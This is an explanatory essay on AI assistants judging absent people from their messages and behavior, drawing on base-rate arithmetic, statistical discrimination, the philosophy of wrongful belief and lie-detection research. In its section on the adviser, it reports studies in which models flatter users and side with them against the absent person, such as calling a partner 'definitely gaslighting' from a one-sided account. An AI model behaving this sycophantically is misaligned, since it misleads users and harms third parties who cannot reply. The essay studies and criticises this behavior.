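# When AI Assistants Should Judge People from How They Behave

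## What it means for an assistant to judge someone who is absent

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for advice about other people: what a message meant, whether an apology was sincere, whether to lend a cousin money. The user supplies the evidence by pasting it in or telling the story. The *absent person*, whom the user is asking about, takes no part in the conversation and usually never hears of it.

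Three requests give an idea of the range:

- A woman has matched with a man on a dating app and pastes in two weeks of his messages. He has twice suggested his own flat for a first meeting, and he turned curt on the day she took nine hours to reply. Is he safe to meet?
- A manager uploads the transcript of a job interview. The applicant gave two slightly different reasons for leaving her last job, and she said "I" far more often than "we". Is she honest and a team player?
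- A homeowner forwards four emails from a would-be lodger, who offers three months' rent in advance and keeps putting off a video call. Can I trust him?

The curt reply, the pronouns and the postponed call are *behavioral cues*, which are things a person did, said or wrote that someone takes as evidence of a trait, state or intention.

### How often people ask

Questions about absent people appear to make up a small share of conversations with assistants, but the total number of conversations is enormous. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. Users asked for personal guidance in roughly 6% of them, and 12% of those were about relationships, or about 0.7% of all conversations. The real share of questions about other people is probably higher, because Anthropic counted only users who asked what they should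 do, which leaves out questions like "what did he mean by this?" OpenAI's researchers put a broader category, relationship advice plus personal reflection, at 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. As for the total, *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that a tenth of the world's population was using ChatGPT by July 2025.

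Surveys give much higher figures than counts of chats because they count people, so somebody who asks twice a year counts as much as somebody who asks daily. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American adults who use the internet turn to AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of those, 53% agreed that they use it for advice on difficult situations with other people. That is about one in seven American adults who use the internet.

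The habit seems common among people who are dating. The Associated Press (2026) reported that people who use AI in dating most often use it to draft messages to matches and interpret the replies. One man told the agency that his friends now send him fewer texts to decode because they ask chatbots. Global Dating Insights' *Arrows Survey* puts the share who use AI to analyze chats and seek advice at 52% for women and 39% for men, though a matchmaking company ran the poll and it is unclear whether the percentages refer to all singles or only to those who use AI. Kim's *사람보다 네가 더 좋아* ("I like you better than people") (2026) reports on a poll of 1,110 young job seekers in South Korea, in which 31% turn first to a friend when something worries them and 26% turn first to generative AI.

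None of these figures covers the manager or the homeowner. The evidence on use is mostly evidence about romance and family.

### Five different answers

"Is he safe to meet?" sounds like a request for one thing. An assistant holding the man's messages could do at least five.

1. Describe his conduct. He proposed his flat twice; he wrote four words on the day she was slow to answer. Anyone with the messages can check this.
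2. Offer several explanations. He may be controlling, or broke and unable to afford a bar, or bad at texting. This is only worth something if the explanations stay open until there is a reason to drop one.
3. Give a probability that he is dangerous. The messages alone cannot supply it, for reasons that the arithmetic below makes plain.
4. Say that he is controlling, or dangerous. This is a *trait attribution*: the statement that he is a certain kind of person, as opposed to a description of what he did. It reaches well past the evidence, because it covers how he will behave next month and how he behaves with everybody else.
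5. Recommend how to treat him.

Some recommendations, such as "Block him before he hurts you," make sense only if the trait attribution is true. Others, such as "Meet in a café and tell a friend where you'll be," are *precautions*, steps the user takes for her own protection that do not require believing anything bad of the absent person. A rough test is whether she would take the same step with a man whose messages were charming. Similarly, the manager can call the references of every finalist, and the homeowner can ask every lodger for identification and a signed agreement.

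Assistants have tended to go from what a person did to a conclusion about what it meant. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, wrote 24 prompts about ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who had gone cold or a date who laughed all evening and then left without mentioning a second date. They chose only cases where the behavior supported several readings and nobody could verify the right one. They gave each prompt to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash, and only nine of the 72 answers kept the uncertainty open. In 29 answers, the model settled on a single account of what had happened or what the other person meant. In 63, it recommended a step that presupposed one reading, sometimes just after conceding that it could not know.

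The study is small, one author did the coding, and the models date from March 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants. The coding also looks too strict in places. When a user wondered whether a friend had forgotten a debt or was dodging it, Gemini suggested a gentle, direct conversation, and the researchers counted that as closure, though asking the friend makes sense in either case. Yuan and colleagues do show that hedged wording is weak evidence that an answer leaves the question open, since "maybe" and "it seems" turned up in answers that still pushed the user towards one conclusion.

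An assistant can also fail by being too timid. *Recognition Without Authorization*, a 2026 comparison of assistants with advisers on Reddit, found the widest gap on the posts that the human advisers considered least ambiguous. In its example of a manipulative older partner, the Reddit adviser told the poster what to do and suggested a sentence to say, while the model validated feelings and treated the matter as a clash of values. An assistant that refuses to attribute traits should still give the user a usable recommendation.

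### From a cue to a probability

How much should the man's preference for his own flat worry her? The answer depends on two quantities that are not in the messages.

One is the *base rate*, the share of people in the relevant population who have the trait. The other is the *likelihood ratio*, how many times more common the cue is among people with the trait than among people without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the men she might match with are dangerous, that 30% of dangerous men push for a first meeting at home, and that 10% of harmless men do the same. The likelihood ratio is then 3.

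Now take a thousand such men. Fifty are dangerous, and 15 of those push for a meeting at home. The other 950 are harmless, and 95 of those push for it as well. So 110 men show the cue and 15 of them are dangerous:

0.05 × 0.30 / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.015 / 0.110 ≈ 14%

The cue nearly triples the probability that the man is dangerous, but he is still probably harmless. Harmless men outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1, and a likelihood ratio of 3 only brings that down to 19 to 3. People find this hard to accept because the cue is informative.

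Three independent cues, each with a ratio of 3, would raise the figure to 59%. But cues from one person's messages are rarely independent. A man who is brusque on Tuesday is likely to be brusque on Thursday, whatever the reason, so counting both as independent evidence overstates the case against him.

For most cues in dating messages, interviews or emails, nobody has good values for any of these quantities. An assistant that said "14%" after reading two weeks of texts would be making most of it up. If the assistant takes the 5% base rate from a group the man belongs to, it is also practicing what economists call statistical discrimination, which means treating him according to his group's average because information about him as an individual is imperfect.

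### When a probability is enough to act on

A low probability can still be a good reason to do something. Let C1 be the cost of acting wrongly, against a harmless person, and C2 the cost of wrongly failing to act against a dangerous one. If the probability of the trait is p, acting costs (1 − p) × C1 on average and holding back costs p × C2. Acting is the cheaper course when

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If the nuisance of meeting in a café counts as 1 and the harm that the café would avert counts as 100, the threshold for taking the precaution is 1/101, or about 1%. Both 14% and the base rate of 5% are well above that, so she should meet him in public even if she hasn't read any of his messages. Because the same step would be right with any man from the app, the precaution isn't an accusation against him.

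A 14% chance of danger does not justify calling him dangerous, because the statement would be false of 19 in every 22 men who show the cue. C2 should include only the harm that the label prevents beyond what simpler precautions already prevent, and the label adds little protection once she has decided on the café and told a friend. Treating a missed danger as, say, twenty times worse than an unfair label would lower the threshold below 5% and allow the label, but it would make C2 too large. High stakes can justify acting on a lower probability, but they do not make a statement more likely to be true. An honest assistant could tell her that most men who suggest this are harmless, that a few aren't, and that meeting in a public place guards against those few.

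The formula leaves open whose losses count toward C1, and this matters more for some of the three requests than for others. A man turned down for a date loses an evening he had no claim to, but a lodger turned down for a room may lose a home. If the homeowner counts only the trouble of finding somebody else, at 2, against a loss of 20 from a bad lodger, the threshold for refusing is 9%, and a 14% suspicion is enough. If the homeowner also counts 8 for the harm to an honest lodger, the threshold rises to 33%, and the same emails no longer justify refusing. An assistant that serves only its user will tend to leave out the harm to the lodger.

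### What changes when the adviser is not a friend

People have always shown suspicious texts to friends, who hear one side of the story, favor the person asking and are frequently wrong. Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* quotes a woman who prefers ChatGPT because her friends can't think clearly about anything romantic. An assistant therefore has to be compared with real friends, who aren't impartial either.

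Users choose what to paste, and they tend to ask after a bad day. Suppose the 30% and 10% above are the chances that a dangerous man and a harmless man produce the cue in any given week, that the weeks are independent, and that the user has ten weeks of messages and pastes the worst. Then 97% of dangerous men and 65% of harmless ones will have produced the cue at least once. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.5, and the probability that the man is dangerous falls from 14% to about 7%. A friend who has met the man, or who remembers what the user said about the previous one, can correct for some of this, but an assistant that sees only the pasted week can't.

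Assistants have also tended to side with the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the evidence supports. In a quarrel, affirming the user comes close to condemning the absent person, and the sycophantic replies in the experiments were less likely to mention that person's perspective. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which models affirmed both sides of the same moral conflict, depending on who was asking. Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of Claude's relationship conversations, and gives the example of a model agreeing, from a one-sided account, that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user. Sycophancy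 can be reduced, since Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, showed about half its predecessor's rate in relationship guidance. But users' demand for it may not change. In the experiments behind *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most participants who had a choice picked the sycophantic version over a more balanced one.

A user can see a friend's loyalty and allow for it, but software looks neutral. The evidence on this is mixed. When Cheng and colleagues showed people identical advice labelled as coming from a human or an AI, participants trusted the AI version less, but it swayed them just as much. However, those who saw the adviser as more objective shifted further towards thinking themselves in the right. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants praised the objectivity of the sycophantic model about as often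 as that of the model that disagreed with them, so they apparently could not tell the difference.

An assistant's judgments also affect more people than a friend's do. A friend's odd theory about men who suggest their own flat for a date affects a handful of men, but a widely used model with the same theory would apply it to every such man it is asked about. With the numbers above, it would be wrong about 95 of them for every 15 it got right. Different friends also make different mistakes, which partly cancel out over a lifetime of dates or job interviews, whereas an applicant can face the same mistake at every firm if they all use the same assistant.

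The conversation also leaves a record. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reports that in autumn 2025 Anthropic kept consumer chats for five years unless the user opted out, Google kept Gemini activity for 18 months by default, and OpenAI was under a court order to preserve even chats that users had deleted. Such terms change often. The lodger whose emails are in the chat can't opt out or delete it, because only the account holder has those controls.

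He has no place in the software's structure either. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* that the standard chat format attributes all human input to a single "user", so his emails arrive inside the homeowner's turn. Researchers have rarely studied people in his position. In the 58 studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, only 8 of 123 recorded roles belonged to people who were involved merely because someone else's data described them.

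Some users feel awkward about this. A participant in the interviews for *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) avoided asking AI about intimacy because it meant "invading the other person's consent". The absent person also loses the chance to reply. The Michigan Public journalist recorded an argument with her boyfriend, with his agreement, and gave ChatGPT the transcript. It described her as the one doing the emotional labor. Her boyfriend was there to read the response, called it a cliché, and later asked why she got the credit for "clear communication". She changed her questions, and the answers became fairer to him. Nobody asked the lodger, who might have explained the postponed video call in one line.

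## Statistical discrimination and the guest mistaken for staff

One evening in 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, hosted a dinner for friends at the Cosmos Club, a private club in Washington, D.C. He was 80 and was to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom the next day. As he walked through the building, a white woman handed him her coat check and, in his words, "ordered me to bring her coat". He suggested that she try one of the attendants, who all wore uniforms. *ABC's of John Hope Franklin* (Ayee, 2015) records that the club had elected him as its first African American member in 1962.

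Gendler's *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (2011) made the incident a standard case in philosophy. Franklin was still one of very few Black members, and nearly all the attendants were Black men, so a Black man in the lobby was far more likely to be an attendant than a member. The woman was wrong about Franklin and rude to him, but she doesn't seem to have ignored the base rate, and it is hard to say what, if anything, was wrong with the inference itself.

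The homeowner with the lodger's emails has a similar problem. Suppose an assistant could truthfully say that people who write emails like the lodger's fall behind with the rent more often than average. Would it be fair to hold that against the lodger?

### What the woman's evidence supported

Gendler discusses the story alongside a CIA handbook's warning against neglecting base rates. Most people make this error when judging which country's fighter plane made an attack, and so get the answer wrong. The woman in the club apparently did take base rates into account.

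Gendler also leads her readers into the same kind of inference. She quotes Franklin's account with the word "white" removed, and bets that most readers decided he was Black before she told them, perhaps from the title of his book, *From Slavery to Freedom*. They were right, but the title would have been poor evidence, because none of the seven authors on one list of the best books about the history of slavery was Black, as far as she could tell. So reaching a true conclusion about somebody is weak evidence of good reasoning.

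Gendler hedges her defense of the woman's reasoning, though, saying that the proportions were high enough "perhaps" to outweigh the fact that Franklin was wearing a suit. The hedge matters, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 50 Black men are in the club that evening, 45 of them attendants and 5 of them members or guests. The odds that one of them is staff are 9 to 1. But if one attendant in a hundred is wearing a suit, and every member and guest is, the odds that a man in a suit is staff are 9 to 100, and the probability drops from 90% to about 8%. He is more likely than not to be staff only if more than one attendant in nine wears a suit.

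Gardiner stresses this point in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*. The woman overlooked Franklin's clothes and age, which would have been unusual for a club attendant, and probably his manner too, since he was looking after his own guests. On this account she made the ordinary mistake of relying on one visible category instead of better evidence, and nobody needs a special moral theory to criticize her for that. Gardiner thinks real cases are usually like this one, and she is probably right, because people rarely know just one thing about the person in front of them.

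Basu's *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other* describes a dinner after a philosophy conference, at a restaurant where most of the philosophers are white and most of the waiters aren't. A philosopher who isn't white is walking back from the restroom when another diner, Jim, asks what has happened to his water. The puzzle comes back if the waiters wear no uniform, because Jim may then have had nothing better to go on than skin color.

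### The arithmetic of judging by a group's average

The economist Edmund Phelps gave the standard model of such inferences in 1972. He imagined an employer who cares about an applicant's ability but can see only a test score. Tests are imperfect, so a score of 70 could come from someone with an ability of 65 on a good day or someone with an ability of 75 on a bad one. If 65 is the more common ability in the applicant's group, the good day is the likelier explanation. The employer's best guess therefore lies somewhere between the score and the group's average:

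expected ability = (1 − b) × group mean + b × test score

Here b is the reliability of the test, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in ability. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, define it as the variance of ability divided by the sum of the variance of ability and the variance of the test's errors. As b rises from 0 for a worthless test to 1 for a perfect one, the estimate of a person's ability shifts from relying entirely on the group average to relying entirely on the person's score.

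Take b = 0.6 and two applicants who both score 70, one from a group that averages 60 and one from a group that averages 50:

0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 70 = 66

0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 70 = 62

The second applicant would have to score about 77 to get the same rating as the first. The employer dislikes nobody, and the ratings are right on average within each group, but equally able people still get different ratings. Applicants with a true ability of 70 will average 70 on the test whichever group they belong to, yet their ratings will average 66 in the first applicant's group and 62 in the second's.

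Phelps's model also covers equally able groups when the test is noisier for one of them. For example, the examiner might find one group's way of speaking harder to follow. Suppose both groups average 60, and b is 0.6 for the first group and 0.3 for the second.

| Test score | Expected ability, b = 0.6 | Expected ability, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 48 | 54 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 72 | 66 |

In the group with the noisy test, high scorers get lower ratings and low scorers get higher ratings than people with the same scores in the other group. The two groups get the same ratings on average, but employers hire the people they rate highest. If abilities and errors both follow a bell curve, ability has a standard deviation of 10, and a firm hires everyone it expects to reach 70, then it hires about 10% of the group with the more accurate test and 3% of the group with the noisy one, although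 16% of each group is that able. Under Phelps's assumptions, the test worked better for Black workers than for white workers. Aigner and Cain found that implausible and cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students.

So far the differences between the groups have come from outside the model. In 1973 Kenneth Arrow showed how employers' expectations could produce them. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) sets out his argument. Suppose a skilled worker is worth 100 to a firm, and it costs 20 to find out whether an applicant is skilled. If firms expect 80% of a group to be skilled, they break even by paying its skilled members 75. If they expect 40%, they can pay only 50. Training is then worth less to people in the second group, so fewer of them train, and the low expectation comes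 true. A noisy test can have a similar effect, because people have less reason to acquire a skill that employers might not notice.

An accurate group average can therefore result from earlier judgments or injustice. The Cosmos Club's ratio of Black members to Black attendants was an example, since the club had no Black members until 1962.

Economists disagree about what to call this. Aigner and Cain don't count Phelps's result as economic discrimination, because each worker is paid what the employer can expect the work to be worth. They did find it "disconcerting" that Phelps began by assuming a difference in average ability. According to Quartz, the economist William Spriggs regards the concept of statistical discrimination as an example of racism in modern economic theory. The algebra holds whoever is right, but applying it requires correct averages, and Aigner and Cain rely on competition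 to drive out employers who have them wrong. Nothing similar corrects a homeowner who turns away good lodgers, because the homeowner never finds out how they would have behaved.

### Whether a belief can wrong someone

Basu thinks Jim owes the other philosopher an apology for what he believed as well as what he said, even if his statistics were correct and he took account of everything he could see.

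Basu builds the case from examples. Mark has been sober for eight months. Someone spills wine on his sleeve at a reception, and when he gets home his partner smells it and concludes that he is drinking again. Many people would feel she owes him an apology, even though the evidence supported her conclusion. In a stranger example, a racist hermit finds an alumni newsletter with a photograph of a man called Sanjeev, and concludes that Sanjeev smells of curry. Sanjeev has just been cooking curry, so the belief is true. The hermit never acts on it and Sanjeev never hears of it, but Basu thinks the hermit has still wronged him.

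Basu's explanation is that people owe each other a certain stance. She draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who distinguished between being involved with a person and observing them from outside, as one might observe a planet. Her example of the outside view is Sherlock Holmes, who works out from a stain and a man's shape that the man is fond of custard tarts. The man is offended, although Holmes is right. Basu adds that people in marginalized groups depend more than others on how they are seen. A white man mistaken for staff at a Beyoncé concert has the same kind of complaint as Franklin, but a much weaker one.

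If Basu is right, many questions people ask assistants are suspect, even when the answers are accurate. Someone who pastes in a partner's texts and asks for the hidden meaning is asking the assistant to treat the partner as Sherlock Holmes would, as an object of study. But she allows that predicting people can be a way of caring for them, and that studying someone in this way is sometimes excusable or even welcome. She also sees that people can abuse the demand for trust. A woman who is cheating, for example, can say that a partner who loved her wouldn't ask about her texts. An assistant that urged users to think well of their partners whatever the evidence would help partners who cheat.

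Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, deny that beliefs in themselves can wrong anyone ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"). They ask how Mark would feel if his partner didn't quite believe he was drinking, but her confidence that he was had risen from 10% that morning to 80%. He would be hurt in much the same way, as he would if she believed only that he was *probably* drinking. Yet the smell of wine may justify a large rise in confidence. If the hurt shows that the belief wronged him, it seems to show that responding sensibly to evidence wronged him as well.

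Basu could accept that morality sometimes forbids what the evidence requires. Enoch and Spectre reply that this leaves people with thoughts that barely make sense, such as "I believe he behaved well, but my evidence clearly says I'm mistaken". They also doubt that people want those close to them to set evidence aside. A man under suspicion would usually rather his friend look hard at the evidence and find him innocent than refuse to look.

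They replace wrongful belief with a set of related duties. Mark's partner may owe him a hearing before she makes up her mind, and a guest at a party may owe a stranger a second look before taking him for a waiter. These duties concern conduct and are owed to a particular person, which explains why that person is the one who deserves the apology.

Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024), in *Morality Does Not Encroach*, change the Cosmos Club story to test where the wrong lies. At their Universe Club, most people from a marginalized ethnic group are staff. Sally, a union organizer from that group, sees Jim, who is also from the group, and assumes he is staff. She introduces herself, hoping to unionize the workers, but Jim is a member of the club and an eminent scholar. Sally drew the same inference as the woman with the coat, from the same kind of statistics, yet it is far from clear that she wronged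 him.

This is good evidence that much of what was wrong at the Cosmos Club lay in the woman's order and the attitude behind it. It isn't decisive, because the new story changes several things at once. Basu could say that the belief means something different when it comes from a member of the same group who doesn't look down on waiters or porters. Still, the woman in the real case could easily have asked Franklin whether he knew where people collected their coats, a polite question for either a member or an attendant.

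### Raising the standard of evidence

Some philosophers want to condemn the woman's belief without giving up the idea that people should follow their evidence. They hold that the moral stakes of a belief affect how much evidence is needed to justify it, a view called *moral encroachment*. It resembles the more familiar idea that the same evidence may be enough for you to know the bank will be open tomorrow if little depends on it, but not if your livelihood does.

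Gardiner describes several versions. Sarah Moss argues that someone who judges a person from statistics fails to keep in mind that the person may differ from the rest of the group. Renée Bolinger stresses the harm that builds up when many people make the same error, and distinguishes permissible signals, such as a uniform, from impermissible ones, such as race. Mark Schroeder argues that a false belief that a Black man at the club is staff diminishes him in a way that "aggravates an accumulated store of past injustice". All three can say that the proportions in the lobby would have been enough evidence for a harmless belief, but not for the belief that the man was staff.

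Moral encroachment differs from the threshold formula in the previous section, which sets how probable something must be before it is worth acting on. Moral harms plainly belong in that formula, but moral encroachment also makes the standards for belief depend on them, and Gardiner objects to this.

One of her examples is a waiter who has good evidence that Black diners tip less on average. Moral encroachment might permit him to expect above-average tips from his other customers while forbidding him to expect below-average tips from anyone. That may be kind, but it is inconsistent, because some customers can tip above average only if others tip below it. In another example, you suspect a man of belonging to a gang because of his clothes and behavior. You then learn that the gang is entirely Asian, and he is Asian. If few people in the area are Asian, this strengthens your evidence, but your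 belief now rests partly on race, so on some versions of the view it may no longer be justified.

Gardiner also doubts that the extra standard is needed. If 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, you can say only that it was probably yellow, not that it was, even though no injustice is at stake. Bare statistics seldom justify a flat statement about an individual, whatever the subject, so the ordinary rules of evidence already count against saying "he is staff".

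They may tell against "he is probably staff" as well. Enoch and Spectre divide the reasoning at such a party into four claims:

1. Almost all the guests are white, and almost all the staff are not.
2. A non-white person picked arbitrarily here is unlikely to be a guest.
3. This person is unlikely to be a guest.
4. This person is not a guest.

They accept the first two claims. Going from the second to the third requires a reason to think that this person is typical of the non-white people in the room, and not knowing that he is unusual isn't such a reason. The point is fair when there is other visible evidence, such as a suit. But applied too strictly, it would stop a doctor from using the average risk for a patient's age, so it works better as a demand to look at the available evidence than as a ban on applying statistics to individuals.

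The distinction helps with the woman who asked whether her match was safe to meet. The advice "Choose a café" follows from the second kind of claim, about an arbitrary man from the app, so she doesn't have to decide how typical her match is, while "He is probably dangerous" is a claim of the third kind.

### What treating someone as an individual requires

People who object to statistical judgments often say that everybody deserves to be treated as an individual. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that this can't mean doing without generalizations. A rule that makes airline pilots retire at a fixed age is hard on those who are still fit to fly. But a medical examination also generalizes, because it only shows how people with similar results have tended to fare. Aigner and Cain had similarly asked whether a test score is a person's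 "own" characteristic or just membership in the group of people with that score.

Schauer did not defend every accurate generalization. He thought there could be reason to exclude race even where it carries some information, because it is so conspicuous that people tend to give it more weight than it deserves. That fits the Cosmos Club incident well, since the woman could see the suit but relied on race.

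Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen holds that I treat you as an individual if I use all the relevant information I can reasonably get, including statistics about your groups. The woman in the club fails this test. Jim, at the restaurant with no uniforms, might pass it, and so might Phelps's employer.

Benjamin Eidelson argues that treating people as individuals means giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have used their autonomy to shape their own lives, and not belittling their capacity to choose. Franklin had written books, joined a club and put on a suit to host a dinner. A stranger could see some of that, and the woman gave it no weight. Eidelson's view explains why this was disrespectful as well as inaccurate. It allows the use of group statistics, as long as they don't displace evidence of what a person has made of their life.

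On either account, an employer who gives the score proper weight may apparently rate the second applicant at 62. She could still complain that people from her group lose four points at every firm they apply to, for something none of them did. Schauer's reply that every test is a generalization doesn't answer this complaint, because errors in a good test fall on different people each time, while a deduction for group membership falls on the same people repeatedly.

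Better evidence would reduce the deduction. If the employer gives a second test of the same quality, with independent errors, the reliability of the average score rises from 0.6 to 0.75, and the gap between the two applicants narrows from 4 points to 2.5. With a reliability of 0.9, the gap would be 1 point. In practice, the slogan about individuals means finding out more about somebody when that is easy, because the less you know about them, the more you are judging the group. The homeowner could ask the lodger why he keeps putting off the video call. An assistant that rates him from four emails without suggesting that question is relying on weaker evidence than it could have had with one text message.

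### Whether chosen conduct is a fairer basis

The man from the dating app chose to suggest his own flat, whereas Franklin had no choice about his race. It seems fairer to judge people by such choices, because they could have acted otherwise and because, on Eidelson's view, respecting people requires considering their choices as evidence. This gives behavioral cues a real advantage, though it is smaller than it first appears.

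Some behavior is less voluntary than it appears. In an example from Goodsell and Hawthorne, a pupil called Mary doesn't look her teacher in the eye, and the teacher dismisses her as uninterested. Mary is interested and paying attention, but she avoids eye contact because she is autistic. The teacher has been unfair to her, even though the judgment was based on her behavior and not on any group she belongs to.

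Other conduct is voluntary but conventional. As Gardiner points out, tipping 10% where everyone tips 10% doesn't show a lack of generosity, though a waiter used to 20% may think it does. The customer chooses the amount, but it mostly indicates where the customer comes from.

Sometimes a behavior that a person chooses is evidence only of which group they belong to. Imagine two communities, each with 1,000 would-be lodgers. In the first, 5% will fall behind with the rent, and 10% ask to pay in cash. In the second, 20% will fall behind, and 70% ask to pay in cash because few people there have bank accounts. Within each community, the people who ask to pay in cash are exactly as reliable as those who don't.

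Within either community, asking to pay in cash doesn't predict who will fall behind. But a landlord who looks at everyone together will find that 145 of the 800 people who asked to pay in cash fell behind (18%), compared with 105 of the 1,200 others (9%), so the request seems to double the risk. A landlord who turns applicants away for it is turning them away for where they come from, and may not even know that the two communities exist.

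We can detect this by comparing people within the same group. If the cue is still more common among those who have the trait, the cue itself is informative. If it is equally common among those with and without the trait (a likelihood ratio of 1), it is only a proxy for the group, as dialect can be for race. Many cues will be partly informative and partly a proxy. Mary's case is different because looking away may be a fair sign of boredom in most of her classmates but a poor one in her. In Phelps's terms, eye contact is a noisy test of her boredom.

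Her case also shows that ignoring groups isn't always fair, because facts about groups can correct a harsh reading of someone's conduct as well as produce one. A teacher who knew that Mary was autistic would have understood her behavior better. Gardiner similarly argues that knowing how few first-generation college students become professors helps people appreciate the achievement of one who did.

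An assistant rarely has the figures to compare people within groups. It has a few emails and perhaps a vague association between cash and trouble, learned from its training text. If a man asks to pay in cash, the assistant can fairly say that he did and that people do so for many reasons, but it has no good grounds for saying that this makes him a risk.

### Judgments from a system that may have no beliefs

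An assistant that tells the homeowner "he's probably unreliable" may wrong the lodger even if it has no beliefs. Whether language models believe anything is disputed, and a system without beliefs could not wrong people by what it believes. But the assistant, unlike the hermit in the woods, has said something about the lodger to a person with power over him.

Enoch and Spectre deny that beliefs can wrong people, but they agree that acting on a belief, or merely expressing it, may wrong someone. Their argument therefore doesn't cover what an assistant tells a user. Weber (2024) argues in *An argument for moral evidentialism* that people must not assert what the available evidence doesn't suggest, and should not believe what they must not assert. The rule about asserting doesn't depend on the rule about believing, so it can apply to an assistant's answers whether or not the assistant has beliefs.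 Even if it makes no sense to blame software, the rule can guide the people who train it.

Basu's worry also applies here, because even if the assistant has no beliefs, the user does. When a man asks what his partner's messages reveal and receives a confident diagnosis, he comes to see her as a thing to decode. If that wrongs her, the assistant has helped cause the wrong.

The case for a higher standard of evidence looks stronger for an assistant than for a person. Bolinger and Schroeder are concerned with errors that accumulate, and a widely used model's errors do accumulate. Gardiner's main objection is about belief, so a company can avoid it by setting a stricter standard for what its assistant says about people. The assistant can consistently think something is 80% likely and decline to say it.

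Declining to share a guess about someone is different from sharing it with a "probably". Mark would be hurt by "probably drinking", and a homeowner who hears "probably unreliable" may well choose another lodger. Gardiner suggests that a belief formed on thin statistics can be acceptable if the person holding it readily gives it up. Two young men in a coffee shop once assumed that she was doing homework. She didn't mind the assumption, but it bothered her that she had to tell them several times that she was writing a book chapter before they believed her. People can correct a tentative belief as they learn more. An assistant's remark about the lodger stays with the homeowner, and if the lodger later explains himself, the assistant won't know unless the homeowner tells it.

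Leaving group membership out of the question put to an assistant can also help. Gendler thought that people who reject racial categories must either fail to register true proportions or work to resist the associations those proportions create. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* (2017) replies that people can often arrange their surroundings so that the associations don't become active. A homeowner can do something like this by deleting the lodger's name and photograph before pasting in the lodger's emails, although the way the lodger writes may still reveal his background.

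The user usually loses little when an assistant leaves out group membership. Gardiner observes that very few people in any group commit robbery, so one can infer almost nothing about an individual from differences between groups. Suppose the rate is 1 in 1,000 in one group and 3 in 1,000 in another. This threefold difference should change what a user does only if the precaution is worth taking at 0.3% but not at 0.1%. Locking the door is worthwhile at both rates, while crossing the street to avoid a stranger probably isn't worthwhile even at 0.3%.

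## Asking whether someone is lying

The manager with the interview transcript might ask a narrower question than whether the applicant is honest, such as whether she lied about why she left her last job. This looks easier to answer because it concerns one statement rather than her whole character. It is also easier to study, because researchers can ask volunteers to lie and count how often other people notice, whereas they can't assign volunteers a bad character.

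A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false and wants somebody to believe it. So the manager is asking what the applicant knew and wanted, with only her words as evidence.

### How often people spot a lie

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical experiment, 41 judges considered 16 speakers, who each talked for just under a minute. Usually, half the statements were lies. The judges had no special training and no aids such as a polygraph.

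People judging whether statements were lies were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They caught 47.6% of the lies. They accepted 61.3% of the true statements and mistook the other 38.7% for lies. The likelihood ratio of a verdict of "lying" is therefore 47.6 / 38.7, or about 1.2.

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 20% chance that the applicant lied, and then a colleague of average ability watches the recording and decides that she did:

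0.20 × 0.476 / (0.20 × 0.476 + 0.80 × 0.387) ≈ 23.5%

If the colleague had decided she was telling the truth, the figure would have dropped to 17.6%. Either way, the manager has learned very little, although a colleague's firm opinion probably seems informative.

Experience doesn't help much in detecting lies. In 19 studies, experts such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and job interviewers assessed the same statements as other people and did no better. Bond and DePaulo also found accuracy within a few points of 50% for high-stakes lies, which addresses critics' objection that laboratory lies are trivial. Some experiments reported accuracy of around 70%, but these tended to be small, and Bond and DePaulo attributed the high scores to chance.

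### Why the cues are weak

People are bad at detecting lies partly because liars don't behave very differently from anyone else. DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues (2003) pooled 1,338 estimates covering 158 possible cues in *Cues to Deception* and found that many had little or no discernible link with lying. Liars met other people's eyes about as much as truth-tellers did. They were somewhat tenser, gave fewer details and told less plausible stories. They were also less likely to correct themselves or admit they had forgotten something. So if the applicant said "in March, no, sorry, it was April", her correction is, if anything, weak evidence that she was telling the truth, though many managers would count it against her.

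Bond and DePaulo think judges look for a stereotypical liar, who fidgets, looks away and struggles to speak because of guilt. Most liars aren't tormented by guilt, and honest people can look tormented for other reasons. When judges had only silent video, they believed 54% of speakers who had nothing at stake in being believed, but only 47% of those who had something at stake. This puts job applicants at a disadvantage, since nearly all of them badly want the interviewer to believe them.

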